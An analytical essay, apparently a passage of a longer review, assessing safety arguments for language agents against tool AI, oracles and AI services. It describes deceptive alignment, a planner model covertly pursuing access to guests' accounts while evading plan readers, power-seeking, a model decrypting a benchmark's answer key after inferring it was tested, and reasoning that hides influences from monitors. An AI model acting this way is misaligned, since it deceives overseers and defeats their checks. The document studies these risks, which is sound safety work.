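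A tendency to agree is different from a hidden plan, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini address in a separate argument. They say that a model with goals of its own would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

### Mining the seabed

A language model learns from human writing, so a referee asked how a language agent would cope with something entirely new to people. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer with an extreme case. A language agent controls a submersible that extracts minerals from the deep seabed, out of contact with anyone on the surface. It comes across an unknown form of life that behaves in complex, intelligent ways, and the mining is harming it. They ask three things about the agent:

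- **Can it think about the creatures at all?** They believe so. Existing software can pick out unfamiliar objects in an image, and the agent could refer to the creatures by a description such as "new lifeform".
- **Will it stop mining?** Perhaps not. They admit that there is a real danger of its carrying on, which one could call goal misgeneralization. They reply that a human might carry on too, and that people could give the agent automatic oversight.
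- **Will its behaviour still make sense to people?** They think it probably will, because it would still write down its reasons.

This is a harder test than the Lego bricks. Everyone knows what stacking means, so the model can use common sense to fill in what the instruction leaves out. An instruction to extract minerals doesn't mention creatures that nobody knew existed, and human writing contains no settled view about them. A rule against harming humans wouldn't protect the creatures either.

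The comparison with a human also sets a rather low standard. A company could run the same model in a hundred submersibles, and all of them might make the same misjudgement. The agent's written reasons would help investigators afterwards, but people on the surface couldn't use them to stop the mining. An automatic monitor on board could stop it if the monitor understood the situation better than the agent did. Even the phrase "new lifeform" might mislead readers, since no one would have tested how the model applies it.

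More ordinary versions of this problem will arise for any agent used for a long time. A commenter on the online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked them what would happen if the world changed and the model lacked a concept it needed. They replied that new concepts appear slowly enough for developers to update the model, but that keeping up with new facts would be harder. Each update would change the network that interprets the agent's files, so developers would have to test it again.

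### How much lower is the risk?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's figures and ask how much language agents should lower them. Each probability in the table is conditional on AGI arriving and on the claims above it being true.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Strong revision | Modest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
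| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **All four** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

They lower the first figure "very substantially" because people can give language agents goals and constraints in words. They lower the second "moderately" because even an imperfect language agent should seek power in fewer situations. They lower the third "very substantially" because people, or AI systems weaker than AGI, could detect dangerous plans by reading them and then disable the agent. They leave the last figure unchanged.

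The numbers come from two ways of interpreting those adverbs. In the strong revision, "very substantially" means a tenfold reduction and "moderately" means a reduction by half. In the modest revision, they mean reductions by a half and by a quarter. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that they find precise probabilities difficult and offer these as illustrations. They summarize the overall effect as a reduction in risk of about one order of magnitude, which lies between the strong revision's reduction of about 200-fold and the modest revision's of about fivefold.

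The starting figures are rough as well. Carlsmith asks readers to hold them "very lightly", and when he tried lower and higher inputs, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Some of his reasons for the figures also concern things that readable goals wouldn't change. He chose 0.4 for the difficulty of building safe systems partly because he was unsure how often dangerous ones would look attractive enough to use. He chose 0.65 because he expected less responsible developers to take the risk and put pressure on others to follow. For the 0.4 on disempowerment, he considered the large gap between a trillion dollars of damage (roughly six Hurricane Katrinas) and the loss of all human control.

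All three reductions also depend on language agents being as safe as the argument claims and on developers mostly building them. If either judgement is wrong, all three may fail together. Carlsmith warns about this kind of error in arguments with many steps, because people find it hard to imagine how learning that one step is true should change their view of the next.

A small amount of doubt makes a large difference to the result. Suppose there is a 90% chance that both judgements are right and the risk is 0.05%, and a 10% chance that one of them is wrong and Carlsmith's 10% still stands. The overall risk is then

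0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%,

which is about twenty times the strong revision. To arrive at 0.05% overall, one would have to put the chance of being wrong below about 1 in 200. The modest revision is much easier to defend, since it leaves room for a chance of nearly 1 in 5.

None of these figures covers misuse. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that language agents would probably make the world less safe on balance, because an AI that is easier to align is also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, accepts that there may be a difficult trade-off, but replies that a world with language agents should be compared with one where AI research continues at its normal pace without any strategy for alignment. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, would probably happen there too. Yum also leaves a misalignment catastrophe off his list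 of bad outcomes, although reducing its probability is the main reason for using language agents.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's practical recommendation is more cautious than their figures. They accept that it may be safer not to build agents at all, though they worry that goal-directed behaviour could emerge unexpectedly in oracles as developers improve them. They recommend language agents to people who are going to invest in agents anyway. This advice only requires language agents to be safer than the other systems those people would build.

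## What language agents share with the earlier designs and what is new

Some of the earlier proposals tried to remove whatever makes an AI system dangerous. The case for language agents is more modest, because it only needs to show that they are safer than the likely alternatives. The table applies the four premises of a design-based safety argument to each proposal.

| | Tool AI | Oracles | AI services | Language agents |
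|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the design removes or adds (premise 1)** | Removes the step that carries out a plan | Removes every output except answers; a pure predictor also has no goals | Removes the single agent in charge | Adds goals, beliefs and plans in readable text |
| **Safeguard (premise 2)** | People see a bad plan before anyone acts on it | A box, a carefully arranged reward, or the lack of any goal | Narrow limits on each task, and separate critics | People set the goal in words, read the plans and stop a dangerous one |
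| **Ability its advocates expect (premise 3)** | Plans as good as an agent's, but slower action | Less than an agent's, since it only answers questions | As much as a general agent's | More than rival designs offer |
| **Why people would keep to it (premise 4)** | Nearly all software already works this way | Technical guardrails, law and international agreement | Developers already work this way | Developers and customers will prefer it |
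| **Where people stand** | Between the plan and the action | Between the answer and the action | At the main choices and approvals | Beside the agent, able to interrupt it |
| **Absolute or relative claim** | Absolute: a tool has no goals | Mostly relative, though pure predictors come closer to an absolute claim | Relative: safer than one general agent | Relative: safer than other agents |

Language agents differ most from the earlier designs in the role people play. A person has to act on the output of a tool or an oracle before it affects the world, but a language agent acts unless somebody stops it.

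### Why the comparison may be unfair

Many critics of tools and oracles argue that a supposedly passive machine is an agent after all. This objection doesn't apply to language agents, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe from the start as systems that pursue goals autonomously. A critic would have to show that a language agent pursues some goal other than the one in its file. That is a serious possibility, but investigators can compare the agent's conduct with the file, whereas the driver has no such record for a route planner that chooses its display to influence what the driver does.

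The claim that language agents are safer than the alternatives could also hold even if their safeguards were weak. If people who read a language agent's plans caught only six in ten of the dangerous ones, that would be a poor safeguard, but a network that never writes down its plans would give them nothing to read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with such networks. They imagine advanced descendants of Gato moving physical objects without stating any plan in words, and call the range of agents that such research might produce "intrinsically unknowable". A neuron-by-neuron copy of a human brain would be easier to understand, because people can explain each other's actions by their reasons, but it would be extremely hard to build. Language agents imitate human reasoning without requiring a copy of the brain.

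The example of six plans in ten assumes that both systems form dangerous plans equally often. If readable agents were so useful that companies gave them far more power, the result could be different.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also say that language agents are "more capable than rival architectures", because the scaffolding lets a language model make long plans and carry them out. Tools and oracles are designed without this ability, so their owners have a standing reason to add it. The contrast with AI services is weaker, since Drexler claimed that his approach sacrificed neither efficiency nor generality. A language agent's extra ability comes from acting over long periods, which is also what makes agents worrying, so the feature that supports premise 3 makes premise 2 harder to defend.

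Machines have also become much better at following English. Soares used Mickey Mouse and his enchanted broom to illustrate how hard it is to give an AI a goal. Mickey programs the broom to make the chance of a full cauldron as high as possible, so it goes to absurd lengths to raise that chance and has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), an online discussion, one contributor replied that a robot run by a language model could take the instruction "please fill up the cauldron", fill it and stop. The contributor argued that if the story had been right about generally intelligent systems, GPT-4 should already have been failing in foolish ways by taking instructions too literally, but that it mostly wasn't.

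This is good evidence about crude instructions, and the earlier proposals had no comparable evidence. The same contributor thought worries about power-seeking and deception were still valid.

### The remark about oracles

The value of the relative claim depends on what else people could build. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that "it may be safer to avoid developing agential AI at all", but worry that "goal-directed behavior might unexpectedly emerge" in oracles as they improve.

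The article addresses its advice to people who will invest in agents anyway, but its last sentence goes further. It recommends putting each additional investment in AI capabilities into language agents rather than into reinforcement learners or language models that aren't agents, because such models might develop agency as they improve.

The worry about oracles applies to language agents too, because each one contains a language model. If goals can emerge in a model that only answers questions, adding a memory and tools doesn't prevent that. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that an advanced model is safer inside a language agent than "operating freely in the world", because it has to express each action in words as part of a plan that people can assess. They compare a model inside a language agent with one acting on its own, but they don't compare either with a model that can only answer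 questions, which is the comparison their concession makes relevant.

Their better answer is that developers could try to reach AGI by leaving the language model at about the level of GPT-4 and improving the agent's memory, speed and means of acting instead. A model this modest would be less likely to have goals of its own. However, today's agents run on much stronger models. Developers could still build agents around weaker models, but these are only one kind of language agent, and the case for their safety doesn't automatically extend to the agents people have built.

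### From the interface to the process

The comparison looks fairer when it focuses on a step that all four arguments share. Each starts from a description, in ordinary English, of what people can see from outside the machine, and draws a conclusion about the process that produces its output. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Google Maps, including its display, has no utility that it seeks to maximize. The argument for oracles is that an oracle only answers, so people keep control of events. Drexler advised readers to focus on services and not on how developers implement them. The argument for language agents is that an agent keeps its goal in a file, so the sentence in the file is the goal it pursues. Yudkowsky complained that tool AI sounds simple only while it is described in English, and his complaint applies to this step in all four arguments.

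Some versions of these proposals do better because they rely on more than descriptions of a system's job. The case for Scientist AI rests on how developers train the Predictor, which is a claim about the process itself. Drexler also relies on limits to a network's data or computing time, which constrain the network whatever is happening inside it.

An important advantage of language agents over tools is that someone who reads an agent's file sees one of the causes of its behaviour. The agent's goal goes back into the model each time the agent makes a plan, so changing the goal's wording can change what the agent does next. The characters in Smallville behaved differently without their stored plans and reflections, which is evidence that the stored text affects behaviour. By contrast, a navigation program displays a route it has already calculated, so changing the display wouldn't change how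 the program plans.

The text is still only one cause of the agent's behavior. The network also has to follow the text, and nothing in the text can establish that it will.

A single language model could also be the core of all four designs. Depending on the program around it, the model could display plans for an engineer to approve, answer questions, perform a bounded service, or read its goal from a file and act. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler notes that language models show intelligence without goals, yet can readily play the part of a system with a goal, and so become one, depending on the prompt. Each system would still fit the description of its design, but any bad tendency in the model would be present in all four. The designs would differ in what effects that tendency could have before a person noticed.

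### Fewer winter blackouts

Suppose an electricity grid operator wants fewer blackouts. On the coldest evenings, demand exceeds supply by 20 megawatts, which is what an outlying district of 8,000 homes uses at about 2.5 kilowatts each. The operator's statistics count only unplanned losses of power, so deliberately disconnecting the district would improve the record while leaving thousands of people without heating.

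With a **tool**, the harmful choice comes from the scoring rule, because nobody told the program that planned disconnections matter. The program puts "disconnect district 14 from 5 to 8 p.m." at the top of its list. An engineer reads this, rejects it and adds a constraint. The district would lose power only if the engineer missed the problem, perhaps because the display showed "rebalance load in sector 14", and somebody then carried out the plan.

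An **oracle** might give the same advice if the operator asked which measure would leave the fewest recorded blackouts. The answer would be true, but the operator would have asked the wrong question. Engineers could spot this mistake as easily as they could with the tool.

They would have more trouble with a public forecast that makes itself true, as in the bank example. A forecast of a 10% chance of a blackout might leave people's habits unchanged, while a forecast of 95% makes households heat their homes early, which overloads the grid. An oracle rewarded for how accurate its forecast proves after publication may choose 95%. The engineers would see that the forecast came true, but to detect the harm they would have to ask what would have happened after a different forecast. The harm would occur only if whatever check governs publication also failed.

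With **AI services**, the choice can result from how two jobs combine. A switching service balances the grid using a list of permitted operations, which includes planned disconnections for repairs. A reporting service correctly leaves planned disconnections out of the blackout figures. Each service meets its specification, and its team sees nothing wrong. A critic service assigned to look after customers would detect the problem, as would anyone who traced one evening's events through the whole chain of services. The harm happens only if nobody has that job and managers approve the arrangement from the totals.

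If a **language agent** has the goal "reduce winter blackouts without endangering customers" and controls the switches, the harmful choice arises from how the language model interprets "endangering customers". A good model would probably account for people's need for heating in freezing weather, so this design might well avoid a mistake that the tool's scoring rule makes every time. If it doesn't, the plan to disconnect district 14 appears in the file that afternoon, and anyone with access can read it and intervene.

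But nobody has to read the language agent's plan. An agent that revises its plan every fifteen minutes produces 96 versions a day, or 8,640 over a winter of 90 days, and the operator will leave most of the checking to another program. If everybody ignores the plan, the lights in district 14 still go out, whereas a tool's plan has no effect until a person acts on it. The language agent has better judgement than the tool at the beginning of the process, but it doesn't need a human decision at the end.

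The agent might also ask to control a neighbouring grid's switches and batteries. That control would help with almost any plan for preventing blackouts, so the request is a small example of an AI seeking power because power is useful. The file would contain the request and a sensible, sincere reason for it. A person checking the file for bad intentions would find none, and would still have to judge whether the agent should have that much control.

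### Catastrophe without agency

In the cases so far, some system has made the harmful choice, even if it only chose between two forecasts. But a catastrophe might not need an agent, which casts doubt on Premise 2, the assumption that removing agency, or making it readable, deals with most of the danger.

Suppose five neighbouring grids are each run by their own language agent, and during a cold spell each agent plans to import 300 megawatts from the others. Each plan is honest and sensible, but together they call for 1,500 megawatts that no power station is producing. The whole region loses power, although none of the agents had that goal. To find the problem beforehand, a person would have had to add the plans together, because it doesn't appear in any single plan.

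Drexler recognized that AI services could cause trouble without being agents, for example through disruptive or addictive applications, or by helping people who mean harm. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, he writes that language models have made the risks from services more concrete and urgent.

People can also supply the agency. With Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, people chose the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the attack. A more capable AI system used in the same way could do much greater damage, and might be available to a malicious government or group well before anyone builds an AI that plans for itself.

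A misalignment catastrophe excludes deliberate misuse by definition, so this kind of case doesn't refute premise 2. It does make the conclusion less useful, because a design could greatly reduce the risk of losing control and still leave the total risk high. Misuse is limited by the fact that conspirators have to communicate, which leaves traces, and that one person can direct only so many systems at once. A language agent that keeps a goal for months without supervision would let one person direct more systems.

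The regional blackout is harder to dismiss because nobody is misusing anything. The probabilities Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from Carlsmith all concern losing control to systems that seek power. If people could also lose control in another way, such as by coming to depend on many interacting systems that nobody can steer, that risk would be additional to Carlsmith's 10%, and none of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reductions would apply to it.

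It is less clear whether such accidents could be existential. After an ordinary blackout, engineers restore the power with no adversary trying to stop them. Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because it creates such an adversary. Without one, people would lose the chance to recover only if the accident were enormous or left them unable to run things for themselves. So premise 2 seems reasonable as a claim about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but much less so as a claim about large disasters in general.

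### Were the earlier proposals refuted?

Most of the safety claims made for earlier designs were never tested, because nobody has built a superhuman tool or oracle. This weakens the argument that those designs failed and so language agents probably will too.

Tool AI did badly as a forecast, and Karnofsky came to doubt that it was feasible. One contributor to *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* credited him with partly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern Branwen's contrary prediction was doing better because people were turning language models into agents as fast as they could. On the Effective Altruism Forum's version of the same question, JP Addison judged both sides "fairly wrong", since single systems had become more general than the advocates of tools expected, yet were "extremely non-agentic".

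Another participant in the April 2023 forum discussion expected agents to be developed by default. The participant said this prediction would be very wrong if, five years later, the best systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to learn as they worked or to take a long series of actions without people, and this wasn't because people had coordinated to prevent agents. Companies now sell agents that work through long tasks unattended, so this prediction has held up better than Addison's remark, though that doesn't show that a tool would have been dangerous.

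The objections to oracles applied to particular ways of rewarding them, and researchers responded with designs that removed the incentives behind those objections. Scientist AI is still an active proposal. As for AI services, Drexler concedes in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* that general agents now look easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably build them. He says language models undercut his argument about the complexity of general agents "significantly (but not decisively)". But he still considers a powerful unified agent riskier than an equally capable collection of task-focused ones.

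Three proposals are a very small sample. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success by adding one to the number of past successes and dividing by the number of trials plus two. If all three proposals failed, the estimate for a new one is 1/5. If only tool AI failed and the other two succeeded, it is 3/5. The rule also assumes that the cases are alike and independent, but these proposals came out of one continuing argument, and later writers knew the earlier objections.

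The record is more informative about whether developers will choose a design because it is convenient as well as safe. Karnofsky expected them to build tools, and Drexler expected general agents to offer little that services didn't. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect governments, companies and consumers to prefer systems they can understand, and think this will favour language agents even setting performance aside. Karnofsky was wrong and Drexler has been only partly right, which is some reason to doubt this forecast too. Developers did build language agents, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted, but they could keep the scaffolding and still let the agent's text become a less reliable guide to what it does.

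## Hidden agency: goal pursuit the design does not show

Hidden agency is the pursuit of a goal that the description of a system's design doesn't reveal. One part of the system may pursue the goal, or the parts may pursue it only when working together. Causing a bad result isn't enough to count as hidden agency. For example, none of the five language agents that caused the regional blackout was trying to cause one.

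*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or strategies that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the designer did the searching. Since the definition depends on how a system works internally, two systems could behave identically even though only one is an optimizer.

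Hidden agency could sit in any of four places.

| Where it sits | Example | Proposals most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A planner's search | A route planner chooses its display for the effect on the driver | Tool AI, and oracles that choose answers for a reward |
| Goals a network learned in training | A network that seems only to predict also favours certain outcomes | All four, wherever a trained network does the main work |
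| A character the model imitates | A predictor asked for a future research paper writes what an AI with bad goals would write | Oracles and language agents built on language models |
| The combination of parts | Daily copies of a service pursue the aim in a drug company's project file | AI services |

Programmers who write a planner's search can check what it scores, and people can look for an agent made of separate services by tracing how work passes between them. In language agents, hidden goals are mainly a risk inside the neural network, where they are harder to find because nobody can read them from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

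### Goals a network learns in training

Training is a search for weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues ask when this will produce a network that itself runs a search, which they call a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and gave them brains that can plan. People use those brains to pursue their own aims, and some choose not to have children.

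A network doesn't have to plan to do well. Simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe. But planning becomes more worthwhile as tasks get more varied, and the paper sketches why with a formula. Suppose training has a fixed amount of optimization, *P*, to spend on preparing a network for *N* different tasks. It can spend *f*(*x*) of this on building a planner, which then contributes *x* to every task. The rest goes into ready-made rules, divided equally among the tasks. Each task gets

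(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 100 and a planner that contributes 10 to each task uses up 60 of it. With two tasks, rules alone give each task 50, while the planner and the remaining rules give only 40/2 + 10 = 30. With 20 tasks, rules alone give each task 5, and building the planner raises this to 40/20 + 10 = 12. These figures are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

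Nobody writes the planner's goal, so training can produce the wrong one. In one example, all the doors in the training mazes are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. A network that planned its way to red things would seem to work perfectly until it was put in a maze with blue doors. This is a form of goal misgeneralization, and it is more worrying in a planner, which can find new ways to reach the wrong goal in places it never encountered in training.

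By this reasoning, a language model is more likely than a translation service to contain a learned planner. Its training covers a wide variety of tasks, and predicting human writing involves modelling people, who make plans. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network able to reason about planners could probably reuse the same machinery to plan. They also suggest that dividing work among restricted AI services might reduce the risk. That counts in favour of Drexler's original design, although services that all run on one language model would lose this advantage.

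All this was theoretical in 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues wrote that systems at the time didn't contain dangerous planners of this kind. They also warned that checking for them would be hard, because networks are difficult to interpret and nobody has a precise general definition of an optimizer.

A learned planner might also do well in training for the wrong reason. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent moves on a three-by-three grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and the trainers will correct its goal if it goes wrong in either of the first two. If it heads for B immediately, they correct it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, they leave it alone, and it can go to B on the remaining three runs. The paper calls this deceptive alignment.

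Deceptive alignment requires a model to have a goal that extends beyond the next correction, to understand something of what its trainers are selecting for, and to expect the corrections to stop eventually. "Risks from Learned Optimization" leaves open how often training would produce such a long-lasting goal, but suggests it is most plausible where good performance requires planning from one run to the next.

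One test of a language agent is to edit its stored goal and see whether its plans change to match. A deceptively aligned model would pass if it could tell the test from real use.

### Goals that come with a character

A language model can also write goal-directed text without any lasting goal of its own, by imitating somebody who has one. In Smallville, a character named Sam Moore, whose goal is to run in a local election, spends a day persuading people to vote for him. If his file doesn't cover spreading rumours about a rival, the model has to fill the gap from what it has learned about candidates. One online commenter objected to the case for language agents on the grounds that if a language model roughly simulates people, the simulated people will probably have unstated goals, as real people do.

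If a goal comes from the character a model is playing, developers can change it by rewriting the character's description. A goal in the weights would persist no matter which character the model played. But developers have to notice a character's goal before they can change it, and an agent may run for months on the same description.

### The party planner

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider how a learned goal might affect their own proposal. They imagine a language agent whose file contains the goal of organizing a Valentine's Day party and whose plans are written by an advanced future model they call GPT-10. The model has unexpectedly developed its own goals, so it writes a party plan that secretly promotes them instead.

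Suppose the model favours gaining access to people's online accounts. It plans a good party for twenty guests, and the plan includes asking each guest to share a calendar so that the agent can find a suitable date. A reader would see a sensible step with a true explanation. The goal written in the file is still "organize a party", and the party takes place.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think hidden agency is less worrying than it looks. They give three replies, and each drew an objection when they discussed their argument online.

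The model is not told that it is driving an agent and has no information about how the agent's program works. Some proponents of language agents conclude that it has no incentive to mislead anyone and no way to tell which answers would steer the agent. They ask readers to imagine being a model that answers hundreds of thousands of users a day. Now and then a prompt asks how someone with certain beliefs and desires would act, and nothing marks that prompt as coming from an agent.

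A commenter answered that a capable model could work out that a program was calling it in a loop, because the prompt would contain plenty of clues. The prompt might be long and full of text in the model's own style, and it might list the ideas the model would have tried first, with the reason each failed. The commenter also expected a highly intelligent agent to need practice at being an agent. If developers trained the model on that practice, the knowledge would enter its weights.

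Another commenter expected companies to train special versions of their models for agents. The reply was that some ways of setting up a language agent might be no safer than ordinary reinforcement learning, but that the argument required only that safer ways exist. This defends the claim about the design but doesn't show that companies will choose a safer one.

The model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so it can't learn a scheme on Monday and remember it on Tuesday. But it might not need to, because the fixed weights supply the same preference at every call, and the model could rebuild the scheme from that preference. Suppose that on Monday the model suggests asking guests for their calendars. On Tuesday, in a fresh call, it reads in the file that twelve guests refused, and the same preference leads it to suggest an invitation app that guests join through their email accounts.

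People can read anything the model stores, so a long-term plan kept in the agent's memory wouldn't be secret. The commenter accepted this for a model that nobody had trained as an agent and whose weights stayed fixed. But such a model could still choose its words so that the next call would arrive at a similar plan. For example, the note "Twelve guests declined to share their calendars" is true and useful, and it prompts the next attempt without mentioning why anybody wants the accounts.

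The replies work better against elaborate schemes than against a steady preference. A model can rebuild only what it can work out from the file, so if its scheme depended on a password it had obtained on Monday, it would need to record the password somewhere. Repeated attempts also leave a record, and someone who read a whole week of entries might ask why a party needs access to twenty people's accounts.

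Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add two safeguards. A model such as GPT-4 could grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and the program would block any plan that failed. Or the agent could act only when, for example, ten copies of its model recommended the same plan. Requiring agreement would catch random mistakes, but not a goal in the model's weights, because all ten copies would share it. A different model is a better check, though it might well approve the calendar request, which is harmless on its own.

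### Whether a model can tell what situation it is in

Researchers have some evidence on how much models can infer about their situation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a test in which Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, was asked to describe its situation. It correctly inferred that it was part of a study of AI self-awareness, although the prompt never mentioned such a study.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) summarizes a more striking case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 difficult questions that require searching the web. After legitimate searching failed, the model inferred that it was being tested, identified the test, and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded twice and made 16 further attempts. This is rare, but it shows a model working out its situation from the task and acting on what it concluded.

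A language agent's prompts may make this easier. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model inside scaffolding receives inputs very different in scale and complexity from ordinary questions, and argues that its answers to questions are therefore a poor guide to what an agent built on it will do. The model could also use this difference to recognize that it is inside an agent.

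Most of the research concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues looked for it in six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator, and measured the average difference in the models' internal activity. They then checked whether this difference could separate real conversations from test questions. Given one of each, it would correctly identify the test question more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% by guessing.

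The models seldom mentioned a test in their outputs. Another AI system scored 3,000 outputs from each model from 0 to 3, and gave at least 93.9% of them a 0. The internal measure barely predicted which outputs would mention a test. When Heidari and colleagues artificially shifted the activity of four models towards the "evaluation" side, average scores rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

These results need caution because test questions look different from conversations, so the measure may partly be detecting the format of the questions. The judge's scores also depended heavily on its instructions. When the judge used a scale from 0 to 100, more than half the outputs of the fully trained Olmo models (two of the six models) scored above zero. On the shorter scale, only about 3% to 6% did.

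Stated awareness of being tested also tends to grow during training. In the larger Olmo model, the share of outputs scoring above 0 on the shorter scale was 0.9% before any training on instructions, 3.4% after training on example answers and 6.1% after training in reasoning. Heidari and colleagues also cite a September 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organization. The study found a large increase after reinforcement learning meant only to improve a model's abilities. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that what models say sets only a lower limit on their awareness, because they may recognize a test without mentioning it.

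Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that stated awareness had only a limited effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved in tests. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made a model take fewer covert actions. One outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model for misalignment because the model so often stated that it was in a test.

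Being able to recognize a test doesn't give a model a hidden goal, but it makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. That ability also makes it much less safe to assume that the party planner's model wouldn't know its situation.

### Reasons missing from the text

A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced its answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an early demonstration by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased prompts with remarks such as "I think the answer is (B)". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes gave reasoning for the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. For a language agent, the danger would be a plan that follows a bias in the prompt instead of the stored goal.

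Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't very worried. They tried similar prompts on GPT-4 and found no incorrect answers or reasoning, but the check was informal and they published no figures. They also argued that nobody would give a language agent's model biased prompts. That seems too optimistic, because an agent's memory records what others say to it, such as the suggestions Isabella received for her party, and these records can enter its prompts in normal use.

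Newer models still have this problem. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing (a "chain of thought") before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the study and repeats its design with more models. The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a user's opinion or information in the file's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that an explanation is complete.

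Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of its influenced answers in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training type and model family predicted this share better than model size did. Three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

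A keyword search found acknowledgements of an influence in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. The plan in a language agent's file is more like a final answer than a chain of thought, so someone who reads only the file may miss an influence acknowledged in the chain of thought. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the chain of thought as well.

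### A missing cause or another goal

None of these experiments shows that a model was pursuing a secret goal. A model that chooses B because the user likes B may simply have learned to agree with people, as Isabella's model seems to have done. Some researchers reject the test itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

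Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail to mention hints in order to conceal wrongdoing, because a model trying to hide bad influences should acknowledge harmful hints less often than helpful ones.

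A bias and a goal respond differently when people change the situation. Suppose the party planner picks Friday because of a bias towards the first date in a list. If somebody reorders the list, it will pick whichever date now comes first. Now suppose the model has a goal of getting access to the guests' accounts. If somebody deletes the calendar request, the model will try another way to get access, such as the invitation app.

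This test is useful but difficult to run, because investigators have to guess the hidden goal well enough to know which routes to block, and a model that recognizes the test may stop looking for new routes. The difference between the two faults still matters for the risk. Both make the text less reliable, but only a hidden goal could give the system a reason to work against the people reading it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the hint in 75% of cases, but that doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that it had a goal of its own.

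### What readable text still catches

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete and still help someone looking for signs of danger. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect chains of thought to reveal misbehaviour. Models sometimes need to write their reasoning down, and they often do so even when they don't need to.

Language models need to write out long reasoning because of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. While a Transformer produces each piece of text, information passes through its layers in one direction. The model can send a result back to the earlier layers for more work only by writing it out and reading it again. A long series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point, much as a person doing a long multiplication needs paper. People can usually follow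 this text because models learned to write from human language, but nothing guarantees that they can.

Preferring Friday takes hardly any reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything relevant. Planning to get into twenty people's accounts unnoticed over several months is much harder and would probably leave some reasoning in the text. Readable text is therefore most useful against the elaborate schemes that people have most reason to fear. But Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms always require difficult reasoning. An agent that already controls a power grid's switches, for example, could do great damage in one short step.

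Models also write things in their chains of thought that they could have left out. Researchers have found phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", and an explanation that the model was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. A program that monitors this text can catch problems that would be harder to spot from the model's actions alone. The text can also show that a model has made an innocent mistake, such as confusing two guests with the same name while planning a party.

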